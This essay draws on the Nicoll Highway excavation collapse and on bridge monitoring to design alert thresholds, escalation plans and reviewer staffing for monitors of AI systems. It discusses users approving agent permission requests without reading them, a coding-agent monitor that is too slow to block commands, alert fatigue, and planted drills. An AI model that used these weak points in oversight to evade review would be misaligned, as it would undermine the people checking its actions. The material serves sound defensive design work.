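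Endicott says that limits on maximum movement are suitable for protecting the surrounding ground and buildings, but that the Nicoll Highway wall needed a separate limit on its curvature. Suppose two identical walls each bulge inwards by 30 cm, in the shape of half a sine wave. One bulge is 30 metres tall, with a tightest radius of about 300 metres, and the other is 15 metres tall, with a tightest radius of 76 metres. Endicott puts the elastic limit of the Nicoll Highway wall at a radius of about 200 metres, so the first wall would spring back if the load were removed and the second would be permanently damaged. An alarm based on maximum movement would respond the same way to both.

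The adjusted model's strut forces were also wrong. The model assumed weaker soil, which pushes harder on the walls, so it predicted larger strut forces, while the measured forces were falling. Endicott believed a correct back analysis would have shown that something was wrong with the struts.

The committee found both back analyses flawed, but all the experts at the inquiry agreed that the second was reason enough to stop work in that area. The committee warned against letting back analysis become "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work".

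About three months before the collapse, a professor also pointed out the error in the soil model at two other places on the project, and the LTA's senior technical staff agreed that the problem was severe. The designers defended their method with movement readings from early stages of the excavation, and senior managers took no action.

### Strut alarms that could only detect overload

Workers were supposed to preload each strut, which means jacking it against the walls so that it pushes back from the start. Endicott gives these figures for the ninth level, where the collapse began:

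| | Share of the strut's maximum design force |
|---|---|
| Required preload | 75% |
| Force at which the alarm limits began | 50% |
| Highest force recorded before the collapse | 35% |
| Force within an hour of locking the strut | about 15% |

The limits were meant to prevent overload, so a strut that carried too little force raised no alarm. All nine levels together supplied only 67% of the support the design required. Struts at the seventh and eighth levels had lost their preload in a similar way, about two months and one month before the collapse, respectively.

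If both percentages refer to the same design force, a correctly preloaded strut would have exceeded the first limit as soon as workers locked it in place. In that case, the lack of an alarm was a sign that the strut was not carrying its intended load.

The strut readings may have been wrong. The Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*, an interim report from September 2004, says that the builder and the LTA relied extensively on the readings, which later proved erroneous. This makes Endicott's percentages uncertain but strengthens the case for a lower limit. An implausibly low reading means that either the strut or the gauge has failed, and an engineer needs to know in either case.

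Comparing instruments would also have helped. An elastic strut pushes back harder as the walls squeeze it, but at the seventh level the recorded strut force fell during April while the walls kept moving closer together. Different subcontractors measured the walls and the struts, which may be partly why nobody compared the two sets of readings.

### The last morning

At about 8 am on 20 April, site staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level. The site engineer checked the computer and was reassured because the strut forces were below their alarm levels. Workers began to strengthen the walers with concrete. When the distortion got worse, they abandoned the ninth level and moved up to the eighth.

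For six hours, people heard loud "thung" sounds from the struts. Strain gauge readings plunged, but the alarm was designed to detect overload, so the drop could not trigger it. Someone ordered an evacuation in mid-afternoon, and the trench collapsed at about 3.30 pm. One of the dead was an LTA technical officer.

Nobody had issued a stop-work order. The committee called this a critical safety failure and held the LTA's whole project team responsible, above all its most senior officer. It wrote that stopping work must be "an exercisable and realistic option".

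Singapore then required site staff to immediately report any reading above its trigger value to a committee of senior and project staff, which reviews it and decides what to do. The LTA now appoints and pays the instrument contractors, so a builder no longer chooses the company whose readings could stop its work. Endicott adds that the LTA now sets limits for each stage of excavation instead of one set for the whole job. This should expose a problem earlier, because a movement that is acceptable when the excavation is 30 metres deep may be alarming at 10 metres.

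These reforms address the reporting of alerts better than how people respond to them. A committee that receives a reading within minutes can still spend a week discussing it, unless the committee has a deadline and the work stops in the meantime.

### Too many false alerts

People stop responding to alerts that are nearly always false or require no action. In June 2009, two Washington Metro trains collided and nine people died, after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the control centre's software produced thousands of track-circuit alarms a week and that staff had become used to disregarding them. Even 5,000 a week would be one every two minutes, too many for controllers to investigate each one or tell which one mattered.

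Coding agents create the same problem when they ask for permission before each action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. This figure alone does not prove that users had stopped reading the requests, since most are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, refusing every dangerous request instead of approving them all would lower the overall approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

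A better test is to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse them. In the company tests mentioned earlier, Anthropic's automatic checks caught more of the dangerous commands than manual review did, which suggests many approvals were careless. An agent that asked only about the riskiest few per cent of actions would give its user more reason to read each request.

### Pressure to continue

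At Nicoll Highway, the builder had to hand over the site to the track-laying contractor within four weeks. Endicott describes a general air of complacency and an attempt to fit two months' work into one.

Stopping work causes a certain and immediate delay, and everybody knows who ordered it, while the collapse it might prevent may never happen. An engineer who was right to stop work may also be unable to prove it, because the trench doesn't collapse. Under the cost rule for thresholds, an engineer who personally bears most of the loss from a false alert but little of the loss from a miss will demand far too much evidence before stopping work.

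The inquiry recommended encouraging workers to report unsafe practices and having companies assess and reward both managers and workers partly on safety. It also objected to the LTA's practice of making the same person project director and the official responsible for supervising the works. An AI company would have a similar conflict if the manager responsible for a product's launch date could also decide whether the monitor's alerts justified a delay.

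### No agreed response

After the collapse, Singapore's Ministry of Manpower inspected the LTA's other deep excavations. The sites had evacuation plans, and their staff had practised them. But *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* reports that the sites had no clear guidelines on which situations called for immediate evacuation.

Without a rule that ties an alert to an action, people have to agree on what the alert means while the danger is growing. On the morning of the Nicoll Highway collapse, the steel had visibly buckled, but the strut readings suggested no danger. The staff had no rule to evacuate the trench when they saw buckling, whatever the gauges showed, so they tried to repair the walers.

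A rule is easiest to apply when the measurement relates directly to the decision. *Structural Health Monitoring of Two Signature Movable Bridges* (Dubbs, 2016) describes two bridges in the north-eastern United States whose staff used a web page of live wind speeds during hurricanes to decide when to close them. The staff already understood the danger of high winds to lorries. An unexplained change in vibration gives much less guidance, and the sensible first response may be an inspection.

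### Unclear authority

Several organisations shared control of the Nicoll Highway site. The LTA was the developer, supervised the works and ran its own building control unit. The joint venture designed and built the temporary walls and struts. A consultant was responsible for parts of the design, and separate subcontractors handled excavation, strutting and instruments. The Committee of Inquiry wrote that this arrangement led to conflicts over who should deal with a problem, and that the resulting "decision-making gap" impaired the judgements needed during the crisis.

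Each organisation in such an arrangement can reasonably assume that another will act. The instrument contractor supplies readings, the builder interprets them, and the owner waits for the builder's explanation. Meanwhile, the work continues because no one has to decide to continue it.

The remedy is to name one person who can stop the work without anyone else's approval. Others may restart it, but only after examining the evidence. The committee also wanted senior managers experienced enough to judge when to suspend work, and wanted the owner to share this responsibility with the contractor.

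### Distrust of instruments

Engineers often have good reasons to doubt a reading. *Connecticut Permanent Long-Term Bridge Monitoring Network Volume 7* (Christenson, DeWolf and Prusaczyk, 2014) collects lessons from six bridges that the state had monitored since the 1990s. On the Sikorsky Bridge, normal vibration stayed below 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, but one ten-second recording contained three spikes of about 1 g, probably caused by cable problems. Each spike would have triggered an alarm set at 0.5 g.

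A less obvious fault on the same bridge was noise in its accelerometers, which had signal-to-noise ratios between 1.0 and 5.5. At a ratio of 1, the noise is as large as the vibration. Christenson and colleagues would be satisfied with a ratio above 10 on a bridge and expect about 100 in a laboratory. They suspected the long cables, but a measurement directly at a sensor was about as noisy. Their advice includes fixing cables firmly in place, choosing sensors whose range is only slightly larger than the expected readings, and checking regularly for faults.

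Daniele Zonta and colleagues have observed that bridge managers often follow experience or common sense instead of monitoring data. This can be reasonable, because alerts about rare damage are often false. But it is a mistake to treat the decision as a choice between closing the bridge and doing nothing, because an alert that is probably false may still justify an inspection.

Distrust of instruments is more dangerous when it applies only to alarming readings. At Nicoll Highway, the engineers explained away the wall movements, which indicated danger, but accepted the strut readings, which did not. At the Brumadinho dam, the instruction was to ignore readings that departed from the historical record. A fairer rule is to check a reassuring reading as carefully as an alarming one when someone's safety depends on it.

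### Deciding on the action before buying the sensors

Many bridge monitoring systems have never had an agreed use. In *Categories of SHM Deployments*, Webb, Vardanega and Middleton surveyed the published literature and found very few systems that had clearly given significant value to the structures' owners. Most had mainly shown that a new kind of sensor could measure something. Published studies may not be typical of all monitoring, since researchers have more reason to write about new sensors than about routine maintenance.

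Webb and colleagues recommend that a buyer answer three questions before installing anything:

1. What information about the structure is needed?
2. What would somebody actually do with that information?
3. Can the available sensors and methods of analysis provide it?

If nobody has a good answer, they consider it acceptable not to monitor. They write that a threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to action. Some thresholds call for an immediate response, such as a limit on the number of broken wires. Others help with planning. For instance, if a bearing has used up 60% of its permitted total movement in six years, the owner can expect to replace it in about four more.

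Owners also need to know how accurate the sensors are, but Webb and colleagues found few studies of this. In the laboratory tests they cite, different types of strain sensor at comparable places on a concrete beam gave readings that differed by up to 30%. They argue that without better evidence, owners will not have enough confidence to let the data influence their decisions, and the monitoring will be futile.

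One study in their survey gives an example of a useful response. Researchers were testing an optical fibre on the Musmeci Bridge in Italy when it gave unusual readings. A visual inspection followed and found a crack in a concrete arch. The readings only had to indicate where to look, not prove that the bridge was damaged.

Germany's road authorities have since received more detailed advice. Wedel, Pitters and colleagues (2025), in *Arbeitshilfe zum Einsatz von Monitoring*, a non-binding guide for bridge owners, set strict conditions for monitoring that is supposed to keep people safe:

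- Engineers know exactly which state is dangerous, and the approach to it changes something they can measure.
- The change is large enough to distinguish from noise, weather and traffic.
- Enough time remains between the measurement and the failure to carry out the response.
- Backup sensors take over if others fail.
- The specialist who plans the monitoring defines the thresholds and the alarm plan, if possible before measurement starts, and the owner or an outside expert checks the plan.

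The condition about time rules out some uses. Dresden could close the river after a wire broke only because it expected a series of breaks before any collapse. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents can take up to 30 minutes after a session ends, so its alerts can prompt an investigation but come too late to stop a harmful command. Blocking a command requires a check that runs before the agent executes it.

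Wedel and colleagues also want contracts to separate each company's duties and specify how often the equipment may fail. Such contracts would help an AI company that buys its monitoring from a supplier. If the contract covers only the delivery of alerts, the supplier has fulfilled it even when nobody reads them.

Good advice alone may not change practice. The research report behind the guide (Wedel, Pitters and colleagues, 2025, in *Leitfaden*) found that few German infrastructure owners had accepted monitoring. It attributed this to a lack of experience and to earlier guidance that the authorities had neither helped write nor officially adopted. Dubbs similarly recommends interviewing the people who will use a monitoring system before designing its displays, and reports that people use a system considerably less when it requires special software.

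### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

An alert can reach the right people and still lead to a response that proves inadequate. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that its abuse detection had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for furthering violent activities. The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided not to because the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

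This case concerns a user's actions, not misbehaviour by the model. It also differs from Nicoll Highway because the monitor worked, people reviewed the alert and the company had a rule for what to do next. The dispute is about the rule's threshold.

A low threshold for referring users to the police would also do harm. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of those users would go on to attack somebody. If the company referred every account, 999 of the people it reported would never have attacked anyone. Some of them might be writing fiction or describing their fears, and a visit from armed officers could be traumatic or dangerous.

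However, a ban is a weak response to a threat of violence. It stops the user from getting help from that account, but it does nothing about the person's intentions, and the company can no longer see what the person writes unless it recognises a new account. Under the cost rule, the benefit of a response is the harm it would prevent. A block may prevent most of the harm from a password stealer but hardly any from a planned shooting.

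A company could add a step between banning an account and calling the police. For example, a threat assessment specialist could read the whole account within a day, look for a named target, access to weapons or a date, and record the reasons for the decision. Nobody can tell from the public facts whether this would have prevented the attack, but imminence would at least no longer be the only criterion when somebody describes violence months in advance.

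### A response plan for an AI monitor

The AI monitor described earlier flags 5,090 of ten million exchanges a day, of which only about 90 are really harmful. Suppose the software blocks every flagged exchange at once and then sorts the alerts by severity. The company could use a plan like this one, in which all the numbers are assumptions:

| Level | Reason | Alerts a day | Who answers | Deadline | If nobody answers |
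|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Score just above the threshold | 4,500 | Review team, for a 2% sample | One week | The exchange stays blocked |
| Medium | High score, or a third alert from one account in a week | 510 | Reviewer on shift | 24 hours | The account loses access to agents that can run commands |
| High | Signs of an attack in progress or a threat to life | 80 | Senior reviewer on duty | One hour | The software suspends the account |
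| Monitor fault | Hourly alerts fall below half their usual number | Rare | Engineer on call | 30 minutes | A backup classifier takes over |

A duty roster should name one person and a deputy for each shift and level. The person on duty needs the authority to suspend an account or stop an agent without asking a product manager. For threats to life, the plan should also name the person who decides whether to call the police.

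The row for monitor faults sets the lower limit that the struts at Nicoll Highway lacked. A classifier that crashed and gave every exchange a score of zero would raise no ordinary alerts. Dubbs's bridges have a separate type of alert for failed sensors, power cuts and lost connections.

The default action matters most when many alerts arrive together, for example because an attacker floods the reviewers. Without a default, an unread alert has the same effect as a dismissed one. The default should be easy to reverse, since it will sometimes affect innocent users, and the company should tell them how to appeal.

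#### Reviewer hours

To estimate the workload, the company multiplies the number of alerts that people read at each level by the time each one takes:

| Level | Alerts read a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 510 | 10 | 85 |
| High | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 680 | | 132.5 |

This is less than a third of the 424 hours it would take to spend five minutes on every alert, and the most serious cases get 30 minutes each.

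The total is still too low, because it ignores the deadlines. High-level alerts need 40 hours of reading a day, so two people on duty around the clock, who supply 48 hours, might seem sufficient. But alerts arrive at irregular times and some take much longer than others. If they arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 minutes, standard queueing formulas give these results:

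| Senior reviewers on duty | Alerts that wait more than an hour | Accounts suspended by default each day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 31 |
| 3 | 2% | about 2 |

The company therefore needs three senior reviewers on duty at all times, which takes 72 staff hours a day instead of 40. This raises the daily total to 164.5 staff hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If each person works five shifts a week, the company needs at least 29 people, before allowing for holidays, illness and breaks. If it can afford only 15, it should change the plan openly, for instance by automating more of the medium level. Otherwise, the reviewers will start to skim without telling anyone.

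Reading only 2% of the low-level alerts also risks missing serious cases. In a week, the team reads 630 of them. If none is serious, the 95% upper limit on the share of serious cases is 3/630, or about 0.5%, which still allows for 21 serious cases a day among the 4,500 low-level alerts. After 30 days without a serious case, the limit falls to five a day. If the team finds a serious case, it should work out why the software ranked it so low.

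#### Changing the threshold

Someone will eventually propose raising the threshold to reduce the workload. This may be justified, but the history of Nicoll Highway suggests several restrictions. The person who approves the change should not be responsible for the product's launch or revenue. The proposal should include the monitor's detection rate on a fixed set of harmful cases at the old and new thresholds, and a review of a random sample of the alerts that would disappear. It should also account for any evidence against the change, such as user complaints or a rise in confirmed attacks.

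Suppose the new threshold would remove 1,000 alerts a day. If reviewers read 300 of these and find nothing harmful, up to 1% could still be harmful, or ten a day. To show that the change would miss no more than one harmful exchange a day, they would have to read 3,000 without finding any, which means reading all of them for three days. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours. If people had been reading all those alerts, the change would save 83 hours a day and recover the time spent on the check in about three days. If the alerts were at the low level, where people read only 2% of them, it would save less than two hours a day, and the company would have little reason to take the risk.

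Each increase in an alert threshold should expire after a set period, such as 30 days, unless somebody renews it with new evidence. The software can keep counting how many alerts the old threshold would have raised. Anyone on duty should be able to lower the threshold immediately, because a mistake in that direction mainly adds work and can be corrected the next day.

The company also has to test whether people follow the plan. It can plant high-level alerts at unannounced times, including nights and weekends, and record how long each response takes and whether the default action works. As with planted misbehaviour, 59 independent drills without a missed deadline would support a success rate of at least 95%. That many drills would take two months at one a day, or more than a year at one a week.
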